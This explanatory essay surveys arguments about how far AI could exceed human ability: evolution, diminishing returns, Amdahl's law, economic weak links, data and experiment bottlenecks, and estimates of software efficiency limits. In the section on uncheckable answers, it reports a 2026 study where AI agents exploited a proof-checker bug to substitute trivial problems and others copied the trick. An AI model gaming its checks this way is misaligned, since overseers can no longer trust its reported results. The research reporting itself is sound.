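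A *collective superintelligence* combines many smaller minds. This works well for problems that can be divided up, such as testing thousands of chemicals, but less well when one mind has to understand the whole problem. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Copies of an AI system might coordinate much better than those voters. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question which tasks large groups of copies could do better than a single copy.

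A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a person and much better. Bostrom compares the difference to that between people and other animals. No number of chimpanzees would design a telescope, however fast they thought. Quality superintelligence matters most for the theoretical limit because it could find solutions that people would miss even with unlimited time. It is also the hardest possibility to assess, because no known mind is as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

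In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses human evolution to estimate the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar layout. Evolution made the changes in several million years, after taking hundreds of millions to produce apes. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, or much less useful, progress should have slowed. Yudkowsky sees no sign that it did, and infers that there was still plenty to gain from better brains.

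This evidence has three weaknesses. Evolution may have favoured intelligence more strongly in our ancestors than in other apes, perhaps because they competed with one another socially, so faster progress does not prove that improvements were easy. Much of what separates people from chimpanzees also comes from knowledge that people built up over thousands of generations. A person who grew up without language, teachers or tools would achieve far less, so the change in the brain may account for less of the gap than it seems. Finally, the trend stops at the human brain, so we cannot tell from it how much further it could have gone.

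Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) starts from research on human experts, who rely heavily on recognising patterns learned over years of practice and on imagining how a situation would develop if they took a particular action. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that these mental simulations rarely involve more than about three moving parts and six steps. A computer can follow thousands of each, and it could also practise on far more cases than anyone meets in a career. Sotala concludes that AI could do substantially better than people, although he accepts that prediction has limits.

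Sotala identifies human weaknesses that affect results, which is more useful than comparing processor speeds. The argument also suggests where the gains would be small. Practice improves judgement only when the environment has regular patterns and gives clear feedback. An AI system could practise chess endgames almost without limit, but it cannot rerun next year's election for practice. Longer simulations help little if small initial errors soon make the result unreliable, as in a long-range weather forecast.

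### Whether there is a ceiling near human level

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) accepts that the laws of physics limit speed of thought and intelligence, but he thinks humans are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. He concludes that both could go far beyond human capacity. His conclusion about speed is hard to dispute, because nerve signals travel so slowly. We can infer much less from physics about the quality of thought, because laws about energy or signals don't show us how well the best possible reasoner would do at medicine or politics.

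Evidence from people also counts against a ceiling close to the human average. Long-term studies of American children who scored exceptionally well in mathematics have found that, even within the top 1%, those with higher scores went on to earn more doctorates and patents. If extra ability stopped helping below that level, these differences should have disappeared. But the studies cover only the human range. They also measure success relative to other people, which can keep rising even on a task where everyone is close to the limit.

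A weaker version of the objection holds for particular tasks. People already play perfect noughts and crosses, and superforecasters may be close to the best possible accuracy on some political questions. But a general system would have no room to surpass people only if people were close to the limit on nearly everything. Chess engines and AlphaFold show that, on at least some complex tasks, people are not close to it.

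### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improvement would make AI more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed people. His case does not depend on an upper limit to AI capability. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that performance often grows much more slowly than the computing power used, as the ratings of chess programs did.

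In Felten's example, chess ratings rise by the same amount with every doubling of inputs. If general ability rose the same way, rapid growth would be hard to sustain. This pattern would not set a theoretical limit on ability, but it would lower the practical limit, because each equal gain would take more resources than the last and any real system eventually runs out of them.

Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could supply the extra researchers. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of artificial researchers could grow 18-fold in a little over a year at the same cost. The added researchers would help with the thinking but not necessarily with the experiments, and their number would have to keep growing if ideas kept getting harder to find.

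Chalmers argues instead that small differences in design ability can have very large effects. By most measures, Alan Turing was not many times more intelligent than the average person, yet he helped to invent the computer, so extra ability can sometimes bring an unusually large return. But Turing also had colleagues, an education and earlier mathematics to build on, and one famous case is not enough to estimate the average return.

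### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also notes that many people have exceptionally high IQs, but few of them make major discoveries. Chollet thinks that circumstances usually limit what a person achieves, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

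Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method performs better than any other on average when all possible problems count equally. If that average were the right measure, general intelligence would not exist. The Legg–Hutter score avoids this result by giving simple environments more weight, so its usefulness depends on whether the real world has the same kind of regularity as those environments.

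Yudkowsky replied the following month that the real world is highly regular, so a method that exploits its regularities can be better across all the problems people actually face. The same human brain learned to hunt, farm and fly to the Moon, although evolution prepared it for none of the technology involved. He also pointed out that surroundings cannot make up for a lack of ability. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have access to much of the same culture as children, but they do not learn to read or do science.

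Both are partly right, because a capable brain and culture each achieve little without the other. But an AI system can draw on existing culture by learning from most of what people have written and using their software, and it can work with other AI systems. Chollet's argument therefore does not show that AI must stop near the level of an individual person, but it does show that a better mind may still have to wait for new instruments, data or institutions before it gets better results.

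### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor think comparing AI with an unaided human brain is the wrong test. People today are biologically almost the same as their ancestors from several thousand years ago but can do far more because they have better technology. On this view, AI is another tool that raises human ability. A radiologist with good software may be far better than one without it, so an AI system that outperforms an unaided radiologist may have no advantage over one who uses the software.

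The choice of baseline can greatly change the headroom, even when the AI and the task stay the same. Suppose an unaided expert solves 40% of a set of problems, the same expert with software solves 85%, and the theoretical limit is 95%. The headroom is 55 percentage points above the unaided expert but only 10 above the expert with software. Both figures are valid. The first measures how much machines of any kind can add, and the second measures how much is left to gain beyond present practice.

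Comparing a system with people requires a limit on the tools people may use. Otherwise, as Genewein and colleagues point out, people could reach the level of an ASI on any task by building an ASI and letting it do the work. They therefore limit the tools to those of 2010. They also consider a different test, in which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its results. That would directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's idea, because it would show whether people still contribute anything. Genewein and colleagues prefer their own definition because they think the alternative could set the bar much higher and could lead readers to forget that people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

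People now add almost nothing to a strong chess engine, but in many jobs they still add a great deal to what an AI system can do, because they know what the work is for and can judge the result. The same system could therefore be far better than unaided people, slightly better than people with ordinary software, and less useful on its own than in a team with people.

### Existence, size and cost

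The brain's slow signals, the way it evolved, and the many tasks on which machines have already beaten people are evidence that there is room for AI to exceed human level. The only objection that contradicts this is that intelligence has a ceiling near human level, which is convincing for some tasks but not for general ability.

There is much less evidence about how large the headroom is. AIXI marks the top of the scale, but nobody can say where humans fall on it. Yudkowsky's argument from evolution and Sotala's from expertise suggest that the headroom is large, but neither gives a figure. Two other arguments give reasons to think it is smaller. Chollet says that results depend partly on things other than intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use tools, which is a higher baseline than people without them.

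The diminishing returns Thorstad describes and the computing power needed to approximate AIXI affect only how hard it is to approach the theoretical limit, not the limit itself. They could keep real systems far below that limit, but a more efficient method could bring those systems closer to it.

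## Limits set by data, experiments, time and the slowest step

A system that never made a reasoning error could still lack the data to answer a question, or have to wait years for an experiment to finish. Its practical limit would then be far below its theoretical one. Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genome, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and production took nearly all of that time, so designing the vaccine instantly would have brought it forward by only a few days.

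### The slowest step

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job brings limited gains, because the rest takes as long as before. If work that takes up a fraction p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on writing code and 20 on waiting for approval. If coding becomes 10 times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster overall. If coding becomes 100 times faster, it takes 20.8 days. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, so the whole can never go more than five times faster. Once coding is 100 times faster, all further improvements to it can save less than a day, while halving the wait for approval would save ten.

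The law assumes that the slow part stays the same. A team whose coding takes almost no time might write thorough automatic tests that make approval quicker, which would raise the limit on the overall speedup. The law also covers only time. Finishing a project five times sooner does not improve the result, though a team with a fixed deadline could use the spare 80 days for further attempts.

### Weak links in the economy

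The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to economic growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

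Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around this idea. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. When σ is 0.5, total output is Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. Two tasks that each produce 10 units then give a total of 5. If a machine made the first task's output unlimited, the total would rise only to 10.

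By this reasoning, unlimited software would add only about 2% to GDP, roughly software's present share of the economy, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. But the calculation assumes that software keeps doing only the tasks it does now. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Software that could also take over management or laboratory work would therefore be worth far more than 2%.

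Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how fast the remaining weak links disappear. US growth has been about 2% a year for 150 years. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The figures are preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when.

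Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to economists taking weak links more seriously than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation.

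### From code to finished software

Software development offers a direct test, because programmers leave records of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

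| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages where people still do the work, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. With that elasticity, unlimited output from one task in the earlier two-task example would raise the total by only 26%, instead of doubling it.

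Some of the lost effect may come from how output was measured. AI tools can write long programs where short ones would do, so 17 times as many lines need not mean 17 times as much useful work. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, although the researchers found no similar effects when applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

More new apps appeared on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores after mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces in the study. The new apps may be worse, or people may be slow to find them, but the data cannot show which.

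The 30% figure describes tools available up to early 2026 and is not a limit on what AI can add. It would rise if agents wrote code that needed less review or could also handle the release. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

### Intelligence as one input among several

In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording uses baseball to explain why extra intelligence can stop helping. A player with an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls, because muscles move only so fast. Kording uses the title phrase for this pattern, in which each addition of intelligence helps less than the one before.

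In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) turn this into an economic model. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector. The result depends on whether one sector can replace the other. In the invented example below, the physical input stays at 1 and the two inputs have equal weight.

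| Intelligence input | Output if replacement is hard (elasticity 0.5) | Output if replacement is easy (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Without limit | 2 | No limit |

Kording and Marinescu think it is hard to replace physical production with intelligence. For example, a school needs teachers and classrooms as well as good lesson plans, and pupils learned less when lessons went online during the pandemic. Their calculations use an elasticity of substitution from research on labour and capital in manufacturing. Kording says nobody is measuring the elasticity that matters, the one between intelligence and physical production.

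Their other evidence is weaker. They cite research showing that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, but the long-term studies of mathematically gifted children suggest the opposite. They also note that the falling cost of computing has contributed only moderately to growth. That fits their model, but until recently computers could do only a small part of the mental work people do.

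A better objection, from a reader of Kording's post, is that if robots are held back mainly by poor software, smarter AI would also expand what the physical sector can do. Kording and Marinescu's model allows for this, since they accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from the same idea but expects much larger gains. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way, intelligence helps little when something else is scarce. Amodei lists five things that can limit its returns:

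- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
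- Physical laws cannot be broken.

Amodei thinks these limits would severely restrict progress at first, but that AI would get around many of them over time. He guesses that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that they could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. Kording expects the overall effect of AI to be "significant yet bounded" and treats trials on human subjects as a resource that grows slowly. He gives no estimate for biology, so the two forecasts cannot be compared numerically. They disagree mainly about whether intelligence can quickly expand the physical resources research needs.

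Under Amdahl's law, Amodei's guess that biological research could go ten times faster requires that at most a tenth of the time it now takes be impossible to shorten, and going a hundred times faster would lower that limit to a hundredth.

Amodei's main reason for optimism is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks that smarter scientists might be able to make hundreds of such discoveries, and that most do not depend on each other. However, missed opportunities look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. He also offers the tenfold figure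 only as a guess.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

### Waiting for experiments

Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing the samples one after another could take almost 20 years. Testing a mixture of half the samples shows which half contains the contaminated one, and repeatedly halving the remaining group this way finds it in ten weeks. Ten tests run at the same time can find it in one week. For this, the samples are numbered in binary, with ten digits each. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each test result then gives one digit of the contaminated sample's number.

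Clever design cuts 20 years to a week, but no design can give an answer before the first test is finished. This design works only because the experimenter can list all the possibilities in advance. In much of science, nobody knows what the second experiment should be until the first has given a result. Ten six-month animal studies that must be done one after another take five years, however fast the researchers think between them.

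Better treatments can shorten clinical trials too. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works four times as well needs about a sixteenth as many, all else being equal. A larger effect does not help when the benefit or harm takes years to appear. A trial of an anti-ageing drug would take decades unless researchers found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted the result.

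Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly. AlphaFold predicts in minutes many protein structures that would once have taken months of laboratory work to determine, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. A protein's shape also does not show whether a drug that binds to it is safe. Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulations can reproduce new organisms or long-range weather accurately enough to replace observation.

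AI research has a milder version of the problem, because even fully digital experiments take time and computing power. Genewein and colleagues expect this to slow self-improvement.

### Running out of data

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence. Three are shortages of data, reliable feedback and new concepts. The others are the cost of chips and energy, the possibility that neural networks are a dead end, the growing difficulty of research, and deliberate slowdown through regulation or public opposition. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which would stop progress and which would only slow it.

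The supply of human writing grows more slowly than the models trained on it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, this would limit how far larger models could reduce error, because one term, B/D^β, depends only on the amount of training text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published values, this term is about 0.18 nats per token for a trillion tokens and 0.09 for ten trillion. If the text ran out at ten trillion tokens, the model's error would stay at least 0.09 nats above the floor, however large the model became.

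Models can write more text to train on, but training repeatedly on unfiltered output can make them worse, because each generation copies the last one's errors. Training on model output works better when something separates the good output from the bad. AlphaZero used a search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose those moves. Language-model developers now do something similar with problems whose answers a program can check. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the training that follows the initial stage of text prediction, much of it on artificial tasks, has begun to use as much computing power as that stage, or more. Developers have therefore partly worked around the shortage of text.

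But generated data cannot supply facts about the world that nobody has observed. If two theories of physics agree with every measurement so far, a model cannot learn which is right by generating more text about them. Someone has to build an instrument that can distinguish them. AI could help design it and might speed up its construction, as Amodei suggests for particle accelerators.

### Answers that nobody can check

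Much of the most impressive recent AI work comes from fields where results can be checked easily and reliably. Genewein and colleagues list examples from 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can verify, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. No comparable check exists for a business strategy or a philosophical argument.

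An imperfect judge becomes much less useful as problems get harder. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half of a system's answers are right, 95% of the accepted answers are right. But suppose the problems are so hard that only one answer in 100 is right. Of 10,000 answers, the judge accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted answers are right. A system trained on the judge's decisions would mostly learn to make mistakes the judge cannot spot. A proof checker that never accepted a wrong proof would not have this problem, even if only one attempt in a million succeeded.

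Progress on hard problems without such checks could therefore level off well below the theoretical limit. In METR's November evaluations, models were weaker on tasks that need judgement, but this does not show that they have stopped improving at those tasks.

A task can also provide useful feedback without having a right answer. Persuasion has no right answer, but researchers can measure how far people change their minds, and AI has overtaken champion debaters in short written conversations. Forecasts eventually prove right or wrong. The hardest cases are tasks whose results take decades to appear, or where even experts disagree about what a good result would be.

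Automatic checks can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly copied it. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the study think they could have contained it by giving the objectors a way to call in a person.

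AI could also help write new tests and check answers. Another option is to judge systems by open-ended results, such as whether they advance a science. Success would be harder to fake, but feedback would be slow and infrequent, which brings back the problem of waiting for experiments.

### Forming new concepts

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts. Such a system learns ideas like force and gravity ready-made, from people who worked them out by observing the world. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. They think it very unlikely that a language model trained on as much text as modern ones, but only on knowledge from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity.

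The model's failure in this thought experiment might only show that it lacked data, so the experiment does not isolate the supposed weakness of AI. A brilliant scholar in 1650 could not have worked out general relativity from the books in a library either. That took more than two centuries of measurements and new mathematics.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer test in 2025, asking whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could have produced general relativity. He said that the AI systems of 2025 clearly could not. Researchers could try this by training a model only on older writing, but far less text survives from that period, so a failure could again have more than one cause.

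The evidence so far is mixed. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move that surprised experts, and AI systems have since proved new theorems. Genewein and colleagues regard most such achievements as new combinations of familiar ideas or discoveries within a framework people had already set up. Relativity and quantum theory changed the framework itself. Most human scientists never make such a change either, so an AI system could surpass nearly all of them without passing Hassabis's test.

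If the barrier is real, AI may be able to overcome it by learning directly from sensors and its own experiments. It would then have to test each new concept against the world, so it would advance no faster than the experiments allowed.

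## How much more efficient AI software could become

A shortage of chips matters less if better software can do more with each chip. *Training efficiency* is how little computation a training method needs to reach a given level of ability. It cannot improve forever, because no program could make a pocket calculator reason like an expert. Software reaches its *effective limits* when better algorithms and data could no longer raise ability on fixed hardware.

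The most detailed estimate of how far away those limits are comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first do all the work of an AI company's human researchers, software will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its effective limits. They use this range in a simulation of an intelligence explosion.

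The range describes how much more a fixed amount of training could achieve. A gain of 6 OOMs means the old software would need a million times as much computation to reach the new level of ability. Davidson and Houlden get their total by comparing AI with the human brain and then the brain with the best possible learner.

### From the first automated researchers to the brain

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Davidson and Houlden estimate a person's lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP. One way to get this figure is to assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second over 30 years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds.

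They then assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 FLOP to train and, once trained, will do as much with each operation as a human expert. It would therefore need 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same job, a gap of 4 OOMs. Because both figures are very uncertain, they widen the estimate to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

The gap depends on the assumed size of the training run. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), published five months earlier, assumed 10^29 FLOP and got a gap of 5 OOMs. If better software allowed a company to train such a system with only 10^26 FLOP, the gap would be 2 OOMs, because developers would already have made some of the possible improvements. The gap depends just as much on the figure for the brain. If the brain did only 10^13 useful operations a second, the original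 gap of 4 OOMs would become 6.

The comparison also favours the brain in two ways. A child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas an AI model usually starts from random values. An AI's training also covers far more subjects than anyone could learn in a lifetime, so an AI that only had to match one person in one field might need much less training. Both suggest that 4 OOMs overstates how much better the brain is at learning, although AI designers could build useful structure into a model before training it.

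### From the brain to the limit

People do not learn as efficiently as possible either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a learner could improve on the brain and give a range for each.

| Possible improvement | Gain in efficiency | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the brain's size | 10–100,000 times | Scaling law for language models |
| Only relevant data | 3–10 times | Time people spend on focused study |
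| Better-quality data | 3–300 times | Guesses |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times | Guesses |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3–10 times | Differences in human ability |
| Better learning rules | 3–30 times | Guesses |
| Better coordination | 3–10 times | Guesses |
| All seven multiplied together | About 7,000 to 90 trillion times | |

An AI could be trained on more relevant and higher-quality data than people learn from. Someone training to be an AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day on relevant learning, and probably much less. Their learning material is rarely as clear as an outstanding teacher could make it. An AI could also learn from examples of superhuman work, which no human teacher could provide.

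Biology imposes physical constraints on the brain. Signals travel slowly, and each connection between neurons adjusts using only nearby activity, whereas AI training can adjust every part of a network at once according to that part's effect on the final answer. But AI hardware has its own constraints, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory, and evolution had the advantage of developing the brain's hardware and software together.

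The range for differences between people assumes that someone could combine the best mutations found in the population and then make more changes of the same kind. The range for learning rules is based on the limited capacity of human DNA, which can hold at most about a billion bits. An AI could therefore use far more complicated rules than the brain's, or have knowledge written into it directly. Copies of an AI could also coordinate by sharing their internal signals instead of using language.

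Multiplying the seven ranges together gives 4 to 14 OOMs. To Davidson and Houlden, 14 seemed extremely high, and they suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between AI and the brain gives their total of 6 to 16.

The paper originally gave the product of the upper figures as 12 OOMs. A reader recalculated it in the online comments and got 14, and Davidson corrected the product but left the final figure at 10. Since this hundredfold correction didn't change the final figure, the top of the range is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

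The three data factors account for up to 8.5 of the 14 OOMs, so the top of the range depends on finding or creating a great deal of very good training data. Davidson agreed in the comments that failing to think carefully about data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. A year later, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) found no convincing case that data shortages would stop AI progress from accelerating, though it expects them to slow the process down.

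### Applying a language-model law to the brain

Only the largest of the seven factors comes from a formula. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a language model makes the best use of its computation when it trains on about 20 tokens for each of its adjustable values. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, as its adjustable values, and assume it takes in one data point a second, or about 10^9 in 30 years. By the Chinchilla rule, the brain should train on 2 × 10^15 data points, which would take more than 60 million years to collect at one a second.

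A much smaller brain with more data could then perform equally well after far less computation. For Davidson and Houlden, Tamay Besiroglu, who had earlier re-estimated the Chinchilla law, calculated the saving at 4.5 orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues' original values for the law give a similar answer. Under those values, the brain's error is about 1.25 nats above the floor, almost entirely because it has too little data. A model with 250 million parameters and 8 billion tokens of training data has the same error and needs nearly 50,000 times less computation.

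But a model of that size would be smaller than the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and far below human ability. Either a second of human experience contains far more than one token, or people learn much more from it than a language model would. In both cases the brain is less limited by data than the formula implies.

This makes a large difference to the result. If the brain's error from lack of data were a tenth of what the formula gives, the same calculation would give a saving of about 75 times, or just under 2 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different scaling law, and their range for this factor starts at 10 times. The formula therefore supports the idea that people would learn better with more experience, but it is weak evidence of how much better.

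### Whether the gains multiply

Multiplying the seven factors assumes that their benefits are independent, but some probably overlap. A learner that gets only relevant, well-organised material needs less of it, so more data helps less. Better learning rules may also achieve some of what removing the brain's physical constraints would. Coordination is a different kind of gain, because it makes a group more capable without reducing the training each member needs.

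Experiments on real AI systems show that the combined gain from several improvements can fall well short of the product of the separate gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the improvements that turned older language models into modern ones. They changed one component at a time in a small model and measured how much computation it needed to reach a set level of error. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold increase. In orders of magnitude, the combined gain was about two thirds of what multiplication predicted.

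Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a similar shortfall. They trained small models with different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and better methods as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, but switching both the method and the data from 2019 to 2025 versions gave only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year.

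Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores. The two findings are compatible because effects that roughly add up in a test score don't necessarily multiply when that score is converted into computing power.

If the seven factors overlapped as much as the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested, the 4 to 14 OOMs would shrink to roughly 3 to 9. Nobody knows whether the same reduction applies to such different changes, and some could reinforce each other, as when a better learning rule can use data that a worse one could not. But lowering the top of the range from 14 to 10 seems a reasonable allowance for overlap, if the individual ranges are about right.

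### Evidence about the limits

A second reader disputed the ranges themselves, asking why better data should give a gain of at most 300 times, rather than 3,000 or 3 million, and why better learning rules should give at most 30 times. The known laws of physics barely restrict either number. The reader concluded that the paper gave no evidence, or even an informal argument, about the limits that would determine the size of an intelligence explosion.

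Davidson disagreed and gave five kinds of evidence:

- Self-improvement might slow down from the start. This would happen if each doubling of cumulative research effort produced less than one doubling of software efficiency.
- Ten OOMs is a very large gain by historical standards, and more than many technologies have ever achieved, so progress could slow down well before reaching it.
- The comparison with lifetime learning gives some idea of the gap between AI and the brain.
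- Readers can see roughly where some of the other numbers come from, including those for the brain's lack of data, irrelevant data and differences between people.
- Experts might have been unable to think of any large improvement on the brain, but they suggested several.

The first two points are about whether software would get close to its limits, not where those limits are. The comparison with lifetime learning covers only gains up to the brain's efficiency. The only evidence about gains beyond that is three rough calculations and a set of expert opinions. They make it more likely that a machine could learn better than a brain, but they don't rule out a gain a thousand times larger than the paper's maximum.

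Davidson accepted much of the criticism. He had produced the less transparent figures by interviewing people with relevant expertise, asking them to guess, and having others review the results. He called the range for learning rules especially ungrounded because it has to cover every improvement the other factors leave out. He also agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper's range, and thought a week of research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

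He then added warnings to the paper. It now states near the top that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results, and it calls the distance to the limits "a massive remaining uncertainty". It adds that some factors, including physical constraints and learning rules, could plausibly exceed their upper estimates, so the 16 OOMs figure is the upper end of a best guess rather than a firm limit.

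### Other estimates of the maximum

Forethought's earlier note put the remaining room for software improvement at 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of about 12. It got this range by adding its own gap of 5 OOMs to Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOMs above the brain, so it is not independent support for their estimate.

Other views of the brain give very different totals. Some participants in online debates about AI think the brain is already close to the most efficient learner possible. If so, only the 2 to 6 OOMs between AI and the brain would remain. By contrast, the reader who corrected Davidson's sum did not find 14 OOMs above the brain especially high, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that the first transistors were much worse than what evolution had produced, whereas this estimate starts from the brain. An estimate of 16 OOMs above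 the brain seemed too high to him, but he thought it was reasonable for someone to use it, which would raise the total to as much as 22 OOMs.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Even if they are right, the theoretical limit could be many orders of magnitude away, because self-improvement could slow down before reaching it.

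The AI Futures Project's forecasts concentrate on research taste, meaning how well an AI chooses research directions and learns from experiments, and do not use training efficiency to measure how far AI could improve. The project describes its most advanced system as one whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional on virtually every cognitive task. No established method converts that lead into orders of magnitude of training efficiency, so no one can tell whether the two approaches agree about the limit.

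### How fast training efficiency has risen

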